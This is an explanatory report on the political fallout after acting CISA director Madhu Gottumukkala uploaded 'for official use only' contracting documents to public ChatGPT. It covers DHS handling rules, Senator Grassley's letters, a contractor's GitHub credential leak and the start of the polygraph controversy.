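# Political fallout from acting CISA director Madhu Gottumukkala's ChatGPT uploads

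## What was reported, and who was involved

Madhu Gottumukkala was acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from May 2025 to February 2026. CISA is the part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps protect federal civilian networks and critical infrastructure. On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that Gottumukkala had put sensitive government contracting documents into the public version of OpenAI's ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. None of the documents was classified, but the uploads set off automated security alerts, according to officials who spoke to Politico, and senior people at DHS then looked into whether they had done any harm. A Republican senator opened an inquiry, and a month after the report DHS moved Gottumukkala to another post. By then he had other problems, including a disputed polygraph test and a demoralised staff,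 so it is debatable how much the uploads contributed to his removal.

### CISA and its acting director

CISA was created in November 2018. Its official biography of its acting director, *Dr. Madhu Gottumukkala*, describes the agency's mission as understanding, managing and reducing risk to the cyber and physical infrastructure that Americans rely on. In practice, CISA helps civilian departments defend their networks against foreign hackers, especially those working for Russia and China, and works with the state governments and companies that run much of the country's infrastructure.

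At a House Homeland Security Committee hearing on 21 January 2026, six days before Politico's story, the committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, entered a CISA staffing chart into the record. It showed that the agency had shrunk from 3,387 employees before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to 2,389 by mid-December, a loss of 998 people, or 29%, as American Kahani reported in *Indian American Cybersecurity Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Removed After Tumultuous Tenure* (2026). Some took buyouts or early retirement, and others were laid off; the chart also listed 65 employees reassigned out of CISA. Gottumukkala told Thompson that attrition had been 7.5% in the past year, lower than at most agencies, and that CISA had "the required staff". The 7.5% figure is consistent with a 29% fall only if it excludes some kinds of departure.

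Gottumukkala continued cuts that had begun before he arrived in May, since Thompson's count starts in January. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, described him as a reliable political ally of the administration who "dutifully implemented" cuts to staff and programmes, demoralising employees and alienating many of the agency's partners. The administration had long resented CISA's work with election officials and social media platforms around the 2020 election, which it regarded as the agency going rogue.

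As governor of South Dakota, Kristi Noem made Gottumukkala the state's chief technology officer in August 2024 and its chief information officer a month later. After becoming Secretary of Homeland Security, she named him deputy director of CISA in April 2025. He started on 16 May and was acting director by the end of the month, while much of the agency's leadership was resigning. His official biography lists more than 24 years in information technology, a doctorate in information systems from Dakota State University and oversight of South Dakota's "statewide technology and cybersecurity initiatives". Cybersecurity Dive reported that he had no cybersecurity leadership experience before CISA. The two descriptions can just about be reconciled, since a state's chief information officer is responsible for security among other duties, but he had held that job for only about eight months.

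Gottumukkala was supposed to run CISA only briefly. Trump had nominated Sean Plankey, a DHS adviser, as permanent director, but Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, held up the nomination in 2025. Scott's objection concerned Coast Guard shipbuilding, not CISA, according to Rude Vulture's *Acting Head of U.S. Cybersecurity Uploaded Confidential Files on Public ChatGPT*. The nomination lapsed at the end of the year, and Trump renewed it in early 2026. With no permanent director in place, Gottumukkala was the agency's most senior political official when the story broke. CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when Trump nominated another candidate in November 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*.

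### Politico's account

John Sakellariadis based his Politico report, *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version of ChatGPT*, on accounts from four DHS officials who knew about the incident. According to Rude Vulture, all four asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. They did not all vouch for the same details, and The American Bazaar (2026), an Indian American news site, gave the fullest count of how many officials vouched for each one.

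Soon after arriving in May, Gottumukkala asked CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer for special permission to use ChatGPT, which DHS blocked for other employees at the time, according to three of the four officials. One of the four said Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" to get the tool, "and then he abused it". This became the most quoted line of the affair, but it is one person's characterisation. No published details show what pressure, if any, he applied, and CISA maintains that he was one of several employees with a temporary exception.

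All four officials said that the uploaded material included CISA contracting documents marked "for official use only", and that none of it was classified. Nobody has published the documents or named the contracts.

All four also said that CISA's cybersecurity sensors, automated systems meant to prevent the theft or accidental release of government material from federal networks, flagged the uploads in August 2025. One official said there were several warnings in the first week of August alone. CISA disputes the timing and says he last used ChatGPT in mid-July. Such an alert shows that software recognised something in what a user was sending, but not that anyone outside the government read the file. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the sensors blocked any of the uploads or only recorded them.

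Senior DHS officials led an internal review of whether the exposures had harmed government security, and Gottumukkala met with senior DHS officials to go over what he had uploaded, according to two officials. One official said Joseph Mazzara, then the department's acting general counsel, helped assess the harm. Another said Antoine McCord, the DHS chief information officer, was also involved in the response. The review's conclusion was not known when Politico published its story.

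All four officials said that in August Gottumukkala met with Robert Costello, CISA's chief information officer, and Spencer Fisher, its chief counsel, to discuss the incident and the proper handling of "for official use only" material. Both men worked for him, and Costello ran the office that had received the request for ChatGPT. TechRepublic reported in *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) that Gottumukkala later tried to remove Costello from his job, but other political appointees blocked the move.

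The groups of three and two officials cited in the report are drawn from the same four sources, so the account comes from four people in total. They may have had reasons to dislike Gottumukkala, since CISA had lost nearly a third of its staff and DHS had put at least six career employees on leave over the polygraph affair. None of the four officials the report places in the review or the meetings publicly confirmed the account. TechRepublic reported that Mazzara and Costello did not respond to requests for comment and that McCord and Fisher could not be reached.

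CISA said in a statement on 28 January that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT for work under a temporary exception, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026). In the passages of its statements that news outlets quoted, the agency argued about permission and dates but did not deny that he had uploaded documents with the marking. CISA has therefore confirmed that he used the public chatbot for government work, but the accounts of what he uploaded and how the department responded come from the anonymous officials, who agreed on those points.

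### What "for official use only" means

"For official use only" (FOUO) is a marking that DHS applies to unclassified information that it considers sensitive and does not intend to release to the public. Classified information is a separate legal category. An authorized official decides that its disclosure would damage national security and classifies it as confidential, secret or top secret. FOUO has no such levels, and people can see FOUO information without the security clearance that classified information requires.

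Some coverage obscured the fact that the documents were unclassified. Rude Vulture used "Confidential Files" in its headline, which is fair in everyday English, but "Confidential" is also the name of the lowest classification level. By the officials' own account, Gottumukkala did not expose state secrets.

That does not make the material harmless. Contracting papers from a cyber defence agency could, for example, reveal which products it buys and from whom, which is useful to somebody planning an attack on it. Without the documents there is no way to tell whether these were of that sort or were routine paperwork that carried the marking out of habit. (Offices do over-mark things.)

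DHS policy requires an investigation into the cause and effect of any exposure of sensitive but unclassified material, and a decision on whether discipline is appropriate. Possible consequences range from retraining or a formal warning to suspension or the loss of a security clearance. TechRepublic read the department-level review as a sign of how seriously DHS treated the incident. That may be right, but a department-level review would have made sense even for a minor lapse, because the policy required some kind of inquiry and one inside CISA would have had subordinates judging their own acting director.

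### What could happen to a file in public ChatGPT

DHS had its own chatbot, DHSChat, built to keep whatever staff typed or uploaded inside federal networks. Public ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's systems, so any file a user uploads there immediately leaves the government's control.

In the consumer version of ChatGPT, OpenAI keeps conversations and attached files until the user deletes them. Its practice was then to erase them within about 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. A very large-scale legal exception applied in the summer of 2025. In May, a federal magistrate judge in New York hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI had ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the requirement lasted until late September. Even if Gottumukkala had deleted his chats the same day, OpenAI would probably still have held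 copies into the autumn. The following February, Senator Charles Grassley (2026), the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, was still asking whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the documents.

OpenAI's terms for consumer accounts allowed it to train its models on conversations unless the user turned this off in the settings or used a temporary chat. By default, it did not train on conversations in the versions it sold to organisations. Gottumukkala's account settings are not public. CISA's spokeswoman said that he had used ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place", which may or may not have included turning off training.

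Much of the press went further and suggested that other users could see the documents. The Independent's *Trump's head of cyber security uploaded 'sensitive' materials to a public ChatGPT* claims that data entered into the public version "can be incorporated into prompts", potentially exposing it to nearly a billion people. TechRepublic was more careful, writing that OpenAI may use uploads to help improve responses for other users, though it also mentioned that there are more than 800 million such users.

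The Independent's version is wrong about how the chatbot works. A prompt is what a user gives the model, and ChatGPT does not insert one person's files into another person's prompt. The only real route from one user to another is through training. The training setting has to be on, and OpenAI has to select that conversation for a training run. The model then has to retain the passage, which is the least likely step. Training adjusts a very large set of numerical weights rather than storing documents for retrieval, and the text that models reproduce word for word is mostly text that occurred many times in the data. A contracting document uploaded once is unlikely to be retained. Finally, somebody has to ask a question that draws the passage out and recognise it as genuine, when the model could just as easily have invented something similar.

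It is possible but unlikely that ChatGPT would reproduce the uploaded text for other users, though a distinctive string such as a contract number or a name is more likely to reappear than a page of prose. The size of ChatGPT's audience hardly changes the odds, because the difficulty is getting the text into the model in a recoverable form. The more realistic worry is that a private company held sensitive federal documents on its servers, where its staff, a court or a successful intruder might reach them, and DHS could not retrieve them without the company's help. CISA advises others on this kind of risk, so it had reason to be concerned even if no other user would ever see its contracts.

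### The figure of "at least four" documents

Many later articles say that at least four documents were uploaded, but this figure is uncertain. The American Bazaar and TechRepublic, which both follow Politico's report closely, mention contracting documents but give no count. Within two days of Politico's report, on 29 January, Pandagle (2026) wrote in *CISA Acting Director's ChatGPT Uploads Again Draw Internal Anonymous Claims* that an internal audit had flagged "at least four" documents. Rude Vulture gives the same figure and mentions a "routine audit" of Gottumukkala's prompts. The American Bazaar and TechRepublic mention automated sensors but no audit. Since Pandagle and Rude Vulture both give the figure alongside an audit, their articles probably drew on a common source.

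American Kahani credited the figure to Politico in an article it describes as aggregated by AI from other news reports. The article dates the uploads to between mid-July and early August, apparently combining CISA's date for his last use of ChatGPT with the officials' date for the alerts.

Another later article wrongly credits the number to Grassley. His letter is dated 5 February, a week after the figure had appeared in print, and gives no count of the documents. He asked Gottumukkala for a copy and a list of everything he had uploaded. "At least four" may have come from confusion with the four officials who spoke to Politico, though that is a guess, and the number may also be correct.

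## How CISA and DHS defended him

CISA's public defence of Gottumukkala came from Marci McCarthy, its director of public affairs. She gave Politico a statement for its story and emailed the same points to other outlets. Pandagle reported that DHS had confirmed he had permission, but the email its article described was McCarthy's. She was speaking for an agency that Gottumukkala ran, so her account, like the four officials', gives one side of the dispute.

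### McCarthy's claims

McCarthy said that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place". The officials had not accused him of bypassing the department's block on his own. They also said that he asked for access and received it, but they objected to how he got it and what he did next. McCarthy did not say who approved the request or why. The office that handled it worked for him, so it could have formally approved the request even if, as one official said, he "forced CISA's hand".

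The "DHS controls" are harder to identify. If McCarthy meant the sensors on CISA's network, those raised the alarm about the uploads, which does little for his defense. A setting that stopped OpenAI from training on his data would still have left the files with the company. If the controls were written limits on what he could enter, breaking them would make his position worse. Only a control that kept the files inside government systems would remove the concern about exposure, and that is hard to reconcile with the officials' account that he used the public version.

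McCarthy also called the use "short-term and limited". "Short-term" is fair by CISA's own dates, since Gottumukkala started on 16 May and last used the chatbot in mid-July, so he had it for two months at most. "Limited" could refer to the hours he spent on it, the number of files or the kind of work. But brief use is a weak defence against this charge, because an upload takes seconds.

McCarthy's most useful point in his defense was that he wasn't the only employee allowed to use ChatGPT. Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT* quotes her as saying that he had "an authorized temporary exception granted to some employees", and that CISA otherwise went on blocking ChatGPT by default. But McCarthy did not say how many employees had exceptions, what jobs they did, or whether they had their exceptions before he asked for his. A dozen engineers testing the tool in the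 spring would be much better evidence that he got no special treatment than a couple of aides who got access alongside him. Nobody has reported that any of the others uploaded FOUO material.

Finally, McCarthy tied the episode to the president's policy, saying CISA was committed to "harnessing AI and other cutting-edge technologies" and to delivering on Trump's 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. This explains why the head of an agency might want to try a chatbot, but not why he would need the public one for sensitive papers. *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024) announced that DHS had opened its internal chatbot, DHSChat, to about 19,000 headquarters employees and to selected users in ten of its operating agencies. It is not publicly known whether Gottumukkala had DHSChat when he asked for ChatGPT. If he did not, his request looks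 more reasonable, but uploading sensitive papers does not.

### Permission to use and permission to upload

The defence works only if Gottumukkala's permission to use ChatGPT covered the material he uploaded. DHS had previously limited what staff could enter into such tools. Boyce, who directed the department's corps of AI specialists, wrote that in 2023 it began letting staff use commercial tools such as ChatGPT "on publicly available information only". Under that rule, an employee could ask ChatGPT to shorten a press release but could not paste in a non-public contract.

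Other departments make the same distinction. The Department of the Interior (2026) lets its staff use generative AI over public networks as long as they keep sensitive data out of it, including "procurement-sensitive materials". The policy postdates the uploads and did not bind CISA, but it covers almost exactly this case.

The department's older rules on FOUO material are more directly relevant. DHS's *Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2004), the original text of Management Directive 11042, forbids staff to pass such information to unauthorised people by any means or to send it to personal email accounts. It also requires any computer system that stores the information to be certified and accredited under federal and DHS standards. The directive predates ChatGPT by 18 years, but its storage rule applies whether or not anyone reads the file. That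 makes it less open to the argument that uploading a file to a chatbot does not pass it to anybody because a chatbot is not a person. An exception to a network block lets an employee reach a website but does not accredit the website's servers to hold government documents.

CISA had a better argument available but does not seem to have made it. Under the same directive, a document's originator, or a manager responsible for the originator or the information, can remove its FOUO designation. The acting director was plausibly such a manager for CISA's own contracting papers. If he had decided that they no longer needed the label, he could have uploaded them without breaking any rule on FOUO material. But nothing suggests that he decided this, and procurement law separately protects some contracting information, a protection he could not have waived by removing the label.

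Another possibility is that the exception itself allowed the uploads. Public Citizen's *CISA Leadership’s ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing* describes Gottumukkala as "authorized to upload" the contracting materials. Although the group was criticising the agency, it conceded more than his own spokeswoman, McCarthy, who had claimed only that he had permission to use the tool. If the exception covered FOUO documents, he would have a nearly complete defence, and CISA would have to explain why it had approved such terms. The agency has not published them.

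CISA never publicly denied the uploads. McCarthy's quoted remarks do not mention documents, and at most her mid-July date implies that he uploaded nothing in August. DHS had taken a similar line a month earlier over reports that he had failed a polygraph test. According to Pandagle, the department's spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, replied that he had failed an unsanctioned test, not a sanctioned one. Both times, CISA and DHS argued about who had authorised something and largely did not dispute the reported event. Government press offices often avoid discussing anything under internal review, so the lack of a denial does not confirm the uploads, although CISA could easily have said so if he had uploaded nothing.

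### July or August

McCarthy said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, but the officials said the alerts came in August, several of them in the first week. The difference could matter a good deal, although Mediaite described her as "slightly disputing" Politico's account. The exception was temporary and CISA has not said when it ended, so if he was still uploading files in August, he may have been doing so without permission.

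The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, since McCarthy dated his use and the officials dated the warnings. Some monitoring software inspects a file as it leaves the network and raises an alert within seconds, but other software searches stored records at intervals, and security staff can also run new searches of old traffic. Either kind of later search could well flag a mid-July upload in August. Several alerts in one week would fit, because a single search would turn up all of his uploads together. An internal audit, which Pandagle's article mentions without giving a source, would fit too. But the officials described sensors meant to stop material from leaving, which a sensor that reacts three weeks late cannot do.

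The sensors may instead have raised the alerts in July, with analysts reporting them to officials some time later and the officials remembering the month they heard about them. Gottumukkala met with CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel in August. Officials could easily be vague about events from five months earlier, though the one who mentioned the first week of August was fairly specific.

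Alternatively, the August alerts may have recorded failed attempts. If the exception expired in mid-July and CISA restored the block, later attempts to open ChatGPT or upload a file would have failed and might have triggered an alert. McCarthy could then truthfully say that Gottumukkala had not used the tool since July, but the documents would have had to leave the network earlier, and the August alerts would not be about them.

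McCarthy said that he "last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025 under an authorized temporary exception". Taken literally, this gives the date only of his last *authorised* use, and he may have used it later without authorisation. She probably did not mean that, but that reading would make both sides right.

Or one side may have the date wrong. All four officials named August, but they may have relied on the same internal document, or on each other. If they were mistaken, the correction would not help Gottumukkala much, because a file uploaded in July is just as exposed as one uploaded in August. An error by CISA would be more serious, because the agency would have misinformed the public about its own director, and he might have kept using the chatbot after his permission had lapsed. A delay between the uploads and the response seems the most likely explanation, since it doesn't require either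 side to be wrong about what it was best placed to know.

None of the records that could help settle this is public. CISA's alert log would settle most of it if, as is usual, each entry has the times of both the upload and the warning. Network records would show when his computer last connected to ChatGPT, and the paperwork for the exception would show when the exception expired. OpenAI's account history would give the upload times independently of either side.

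### What DHS had to do after an exposure

DHS issued its directive on For Official Use Only (FOUO) information in May 2004 and revised it as Management Directive 11042.1 on 6 January 2005. POGO's *DHS Closes the Door on Accessing FOIA-able Information* (2005), a letter in which the watchdog group objected to the new rules, gives the revision date. The DHS web page for the revision, *Management Directive 11042.1 Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2015), was last published in August 2015.

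It is less certain which text applied in the summer of 2025. Federal agencies have been replacing labels such as FOUO with a single one, "controlled unclassified information", and DHS's *3004.470-3 Policy*, which covers contractors, already uses the newer term. But the change has been slow, and the Coast Guard, another part of DHS, began marking new documents this way only in July 2026 (Barido, 2026, *Coast Guard adopts ‘CUI’ framework to better protect sensitive information*). The officials said that CISA's documents still had the old marking, so the old procedure or something close to it probably applied.

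The 2004 text requires anyone who learns of or suspects an exposure to report it by the next working day to the document's originator and the local security official. If the incident involves a DHS computer system, a report also goes to the computer security response centre of the agency concerned. The security official or another appointed person then conducts the inquiry into the cause, the effect and any discipline.

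The 2004 wording provides for this inquiry "at the request of the originator". TechRepublic says any such exposure should trigger an investigation, which may reflect a later text or a simplified summary of the old one. Requiring the originator's request could have been awkward in this case, because the originator of a CISA contracting document was presumably one of Gottumukkala's subordinates. The directive also makes the head of each part of DHS responsible for compliance, which at CISA meant Gottumukkala. The department-level review avoided at least some of this difficulty.

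The 2004 text does not mention the range of penalties from retraining to loss of clearance. It leaves supervisors to take corrective action "as appropriate", and Gottumukkala's supervisor was in effect Noem, who had given him the job. Loss of clearance would have been the most serious penalty, because nobody can realistically run CISA without access to classified intelligence. His August meeting about the proper handling of FOUO material looks like retraining, though no one has publicly described it as a penalty.

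### Whether the review reached a finding

DHS has not published a finding or a sanction. CISA would not tell Ars Technica, a technology news site, whether the review had ended, although Politico's story appeared more than five months after the August alerts.

In her quoted remarks, McCarthy did not say that the review had cleared Gottumukkala, though she would have had good reason to mention it if it had. Her omission is some evidence, though not strong, that the review had not cleared him by then. Agencies are often reluctant to discuss personnel matters, and the review may have ended without a written conclusion or never been finished. The department praised him when he left the post in February, but that does not settle the question either, because an employer can praise a departing official whatever an internal review found.

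Grassley asked in February for an unredacted copy of the review, but the Senate had apparently learned little more by the summer. On 11 June, Grassley (2026) wrote to Nicholas Andersen, Gottumukkala's successor as acting director, about a contractor's employee who had reportedly left CISA passwords and cloud keys in a public online repository. He mentioned the ChatGPT uploads only as "allegations" that the previous acting director "may have exposed" sensitive information, and did not refer to any reply from the agency.

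## Senator Grassley's inquiry

On 5 February, nine days after Politico's story, Grassley (2026) sent Gottumukkala eight questions and asked for answers by 19 February. He wrote as chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee and argued that protecting sensitive information at the agency in charge of the country's cybersecurity "starts at the top". He addressed the letter to Gottumukkala alone, which was slightly awkward because most of the questions concerned Gottumukkala's own conduct, and because senior officials at DHS, not CISA, had led the internal review Grassley wanted to see.

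### The eight questions

Grassley first asked Gottumukkala whether each of Politico's allegations was accurate. A full answer would have had to go beyond McCarthy's statements and confirm or deny that the files carried the FOUO marking, that sensors flagged them in August and that Gottumukkala had pressed staff for access. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* (2026) wrongly describes McCarthy's mid-July date as "disproving" the officials' timeline.

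Three of Grassley's questions were about the permission. He asked why Gottumukkala had wanted the public version of ChatGPT and requested the records behind the approval, which would presumably show who approved it and whether the exception still covered him in August. He also asked about McCarthy's phrase "short-term and limited", both what that scope was and what the "actual scope" had been. The distinction matters because an official can receive a narrow permission and then exceed it. Grassley also asked for any guidance Gottumukkala had received. If he had been told in writing to keep FOUO material out of ChatGPT, he could not defend the uploads by saying he had permission. If he had received no guidance, the office that granted the exception would share the blame, though the department's general rules on FOUO material would still have applied.

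Grassley also asked for a list and copies of everything Gottumukkala had uploaded, which would show how many documents there were and how much harm they could do.

Grassley asked for the unredacted internal review and its findings. This was probably the most valuable request in his letter, since the reviewers had spoken to Gottumukkala and could have seen the alerts and the files. DHS's answer would show whether it had finished the review and, if so, whether it had found any harm and whether anyone had recommended discipline.

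Grassley asked only one question about repairing the damage, which was whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents and, if not, why not. A removal request would suggest that officials took the exposure seriously at the time. Failing to make one would look careless, though it might have achieved little because a court order then in force prohibited deleting chats.

The last question was whether Gottumukkala had continued to use public ChatGPT for government business or planned to. McCarthy had already said that he stopped in mid-July, but she had not said whether he might start again.

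Grassley did not ask how many other employees had exceptions, although the claim that Gottumukkala got no special treatment depends on that number. He also did not ask for the sensor logs by name, but his request covered them. He asked for all records of the actual use, and his definition of "records" included electronic data as well as emails, calendar entries and drafts.

### What a committee chairman can compel

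Gottumukkala could have ignored Grassley's letter without breaking any law. A committee chairman's letter matters more than another senator's mainly because Senate rules let standing committees subpoena witnesses and documents. Under the Judiciary Committee's rules in recent Congresses, the chairman can issue a subpoena if the ranking member agrees or a majority of the committee votes for it. Democrats would probably have agreed to one in this case, but Grassley does not appear to have sought it.

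Enforcing a subpoena against the executive branch is harder. The Senate can hold an official in contempt, but the decision to prosecute belongs to the Justice Department, which is under the same president as the official. The Senate can also sue to enforce its subpoenas, but the statute that allows this largely exempts officials who refuse on the administration's behalf. Chairmen therefore tend to bargain, and Grassley had a good deal of leverage because his committee handles the president's nominees for judgeships and senior Justice Department posts.

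His chairmanship also affected how CISA had to treat the letter. In 2017 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that only the two chambers, their committees and committee chairmen can make official oversight inquiries. On that view, agencies have wide discretion over letters from the minority. Grassley, who was also a chairman then, objected strongly to the advice. In July 2025 two Democratic ranking members complained that they had received no "meaningful response" to questions about access to CISA by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team (Morelle and Padilla, 2025).

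Grassley's party also mattered, because DHS could not easily dismiss a senior Republican's question as an attack on the president's appointees. Nor was Grassley known for such attacks. Two months before his letter, Fortune (2025) reported criticism that he had gone easy on the administration. He had defended Emil Bove, a Trump nominee, from what he called "unfair accusations", and had passed up a chance to press the FBI director, Kash Patel, over the firing of agents. Even so, the letter is weak evidence that Republicans were losing patience with Gottumukkala. Questioning him carried little political risk, since he was an acting official whom the Senate had never confirmed and whom Trump did not intend to keep in the job. Grassley had also been writing similar letters to CISA for two years, under administrations of both parties.

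The Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, not the Judiciary Committee, is CISA's main overseer in the Senate and handles nominations for CISA director. After hackers broke into CISA systems in January 2024, DHS sent the notice required by federal law to the leaders of seven committees, including the homeland security committees of both chambers, but not to Judiciary. CISA could have told Grassley that his committee had no authority over the matter, though there is no sign that it did. Another agency seems to have tried this argument. Grassley (2026) complained in June that the Department of War inspector general's office had in effect told him that Judiciary had "no business overseeing the Department".

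Grassley will lose his chairman's powers in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reported that they won both the House and the Senate in November 2026. Grassley could still try to get answers by holding up a nominee, as any senator can. Scott did this to Plankey over shipbuilding, and *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a Democrat and a Republican planned to do the same to Michael LoSapio, Trump's new choice to lead CISA.

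### His earlier letters to CISA

Grassley had reason to expect an incomplete answer. In March 2024, when he was the senior Republican on the Budget Committee, he wrote to CISA about its priorities, and later said its reply had not fully answered his questions. On 3 July Grassley (2024) asked nine more questions about the January 2024 break-in. The hackers had reached a system holding personal details of 506,191 people whom the government had vetted for access to high-risk chemical facilities.

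Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, replied on 1 August. The following March, Grassley (2025) counted four questions she had not answered and three she had answered in part. CISA had also not supplied records he had requested, including its security assessment of the systems and its formal notices to those affected. Easterly had written that CISA had seen no "indications" that anyone improperly accessed or removed records. In April 2024, however, DHS had notified Congress that CISA had such limited visibility into the old system that it could not rule out access or theft "with a high degree of confidence".

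Grassley published that notice on his website as an exhibit to the March 2025 letter, still marked "For Official Use Only." The DHS rules on such material do not bind senators. CISA may therefore have had reason to hesitate before sending him the ChatGPT documents, since he might have published those too. The notice describes how CISA encrypted the data and discloses that copies of the encryption keys were in the same environment, which gives some idea of the material DHS marks this way.

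No reply to the February letter has turned up, but CISA may well have sent one privately. In 2024 it told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it answers the senator directly and does not comment on congressional letters. Grassley sometimes publishes the replies he gets, including CISA (2024) on threats to critical infrastructure, but he did not publish Easterly's reply until seven months later, when he attached it to his complaint.

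A missed deadline would not mean much either. Grassley gave CISA two weeks in July 2024 and again in March 2025, but its three dated replies from 2024 took between four and nine weeks. At that pace, an answer to the February letter would have arrived in March or early April 2026. By then Gottumukkala had left, and his successor, Andersen, would have had to sign it. Grassley's June letter to Andersen doesn't mention a reply, but that is only weak evidence that CISA never sent one, because the same letter lists his July 2024 letter without mentioning CISA's reply, which it certainly sent.

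### The GitHub leak

The June letter was about a different and much larger exposure. An employee of a CISA contractor kept a public collection of files called "Private-CISA" in a personal account on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported on 18 May that the contractor was Nightwing, a Virginia company, and that the collection dated from 13 November 2025. It contained administrator credentials for three accounts on Amazon's cloud service for government work, and unencrypted usernames and passwords for dozens of internal CISA systems. GitHub normally blocks users from publishing such secrets, but the employee had turned this block off.

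Philippe Caturegli, who runs a security consultancy, thought the employee was probably using GitHub to move files between a work laptop and a home computer. If so, the employee did it for convenience, and Gottumukkala may have had the same motive.

GitGuardian, a security firm that scans public code for exposed passwords, found the collection and, on 15 May, asked Krebs for help reaching CISA. In July, *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (Krebs, 2026) reported the firm's complaint that CISA had ignored nine automated alerts before 15 May. The complaint may be unfair, because GitGuardian sends its alerts to the account that exposed the secrets. They may have reached only the contractor's employee, who used both a personal email address and one associated with CISA.

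The collection came down soon after CISA learned of it, but the Amazon keys kept working for another 48 hours. Krebs on Security (2026) later reported, on 22 May, that a key giving full access to all the code in one of CISA's own GitHub accounts had still been valid on 20 May. In its first public statement, CISA said there was "no indication that any sensitive data was compromised".

Democrats in both chambers wrote to Andersen on 19 May. On 11 June Grassley (2026) followed with six questions and a deadline of 25 June. He asked what had happened, how long the credentials had been public, whether CISA had replaced them all, whether anyone had taken data, what rules applied to contractors and what CISA had done to prevent a repeat. He cited his ChatGPT letter but did not say that one incident had led to the other. His question about the rules for contractors' use of "external public versions"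 of cloud services closely resembles his February questions about the "public version" of ChatGPT. He seems to have seen both incidents as people putting CISA's information into outside services that the agency did not control.

No direct reply to this letter has turned up either, but on 9 July, two weeks after the deadline, CISA's acting chief information officer and acting chief information security officer published a review of the incident. According to MeriTalk's *CISA details lessons learned from GitHub credentials leak*, it was the agency's first public account since it confirmed the leak in May.

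The review covers perhaps half of what Grassley asked. CISA confirmed that a contractor had copied credentials to a personal public account, and said it had since replaced every credential in the environments the contractor administered. It listed its corrective measures in some detail, including new limits on uploads to public code sites, and conceded that it had lacked a plan for this type of incident. But it did not name Nightwing or say how long the files had been public. It said only that replacing keys took "longer than anticipated", and it did not publish the contractor policies or incident records that Grassley wanted.

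CISA's most important finding was that, according to its logs, "leaked credentials were not used outside of CISA's environments" and no customer or mission data was exposed. This is better evidence than Easterly could offer in 2024, when the logs were too poor to rule anything out. But it is hard to reconcile with Caturegli's statement that he had tested the Amazon keys himself and they worked. CISA may have meant that nobody used the credentials to enter systems outside its own, or it may have disregarded tests by researchers. If it meant the former, the finding does not rule out an intruder inside CISA's systems.

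### How the two incidents compare

The GitHub leak was far more dangerous than Gottumukkala's ChatGPT uploads. A working administrator password lets a stranger into a system, while a contracting document at most helps someone plan an attack. Anyone on the internet could open the GitHub files, and criminals watch the site's public feed for newly posted keys. Gottumukkala's uploads went to one company's servers, under his own account. However, CISA could make the leaked GitHub credentials useless by replacing them, which it cannot do with the contents of a document.

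CISA also had much better defences against the ChatGPT uploads. It blocked the site by default, and its sensors detected the files, according to the officials. The GitHub collection was public for six months until an outside firm reported it. Adam Boileau, a co-host of the security podcast Risky Business, argued that no technical control could have stopped a contractor determined to use a personal account. CISA later limited uploads, which suggests it thought controls could at least help. The agency already had a control on ChatGPT but made an exception for the acting director.

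Some of the GitHub exposure occurred while Gottumukkala was in charge, since the contractor's employee created the collection three months after Gottumukkala's August meeting about handling FOUO material. But that hardly makes him responsible for it, and according to one security researcher, the worst of the secrets went online in late April 2026, about two months after he left.

CISA immediately revoked the contractor employee's access and published its review within eight weeks. Gottumukkala kept his post for about six months after the August alerts, and neither CISA nor DHS has published anything comparable about his uploads. The difference in rank is an obvious explanation, but probably not the only one. Outsiders had copies of the GitHub files and could check CISA's statements against them, so the agency had little to gain by keeping quiet. Only the government and OpenAI are known to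 have had the documents uploaded to ChatGPT. CISA also had new leadership by July, and an agency can discuss a contractor's mistake more frankly than its director's.

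## The response in the House of Representatives

When Politico reported the ChatGPT uploads, House Democrats had already spent five weeks pursuing Gottumukkala over a polygraph test he had reportedly failed. Politico had reported on 21 December 2025 that he failed the test that summer while seeking access to highly secret intelligence, and that DHS then suspended the people who helped arrange it. Two days later, three senior Democrats questioned whether he was fit to run CISA. The ChatGPT story gave them another reason to doubt his judgement, but their letters both before and after it were about the polygraph.

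### The polygraph test of July 2025

The intelligence belonged to another agency, which had shared it with CISA as a "controlled access program", a category too sensitive for an ordinary security clearance. CISA staff could see it only if they needed it for their work and passed a counterintelligence polygraph. According to a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025), CISA employees told Gottumukkala about both conditions and said that previous senior leaders had not sought access because it was not essential to their job. A senior CISA official refused his first request because he had no urgent need for the information. His second request was approved on condition that he pass the polygraph, but he failed it.

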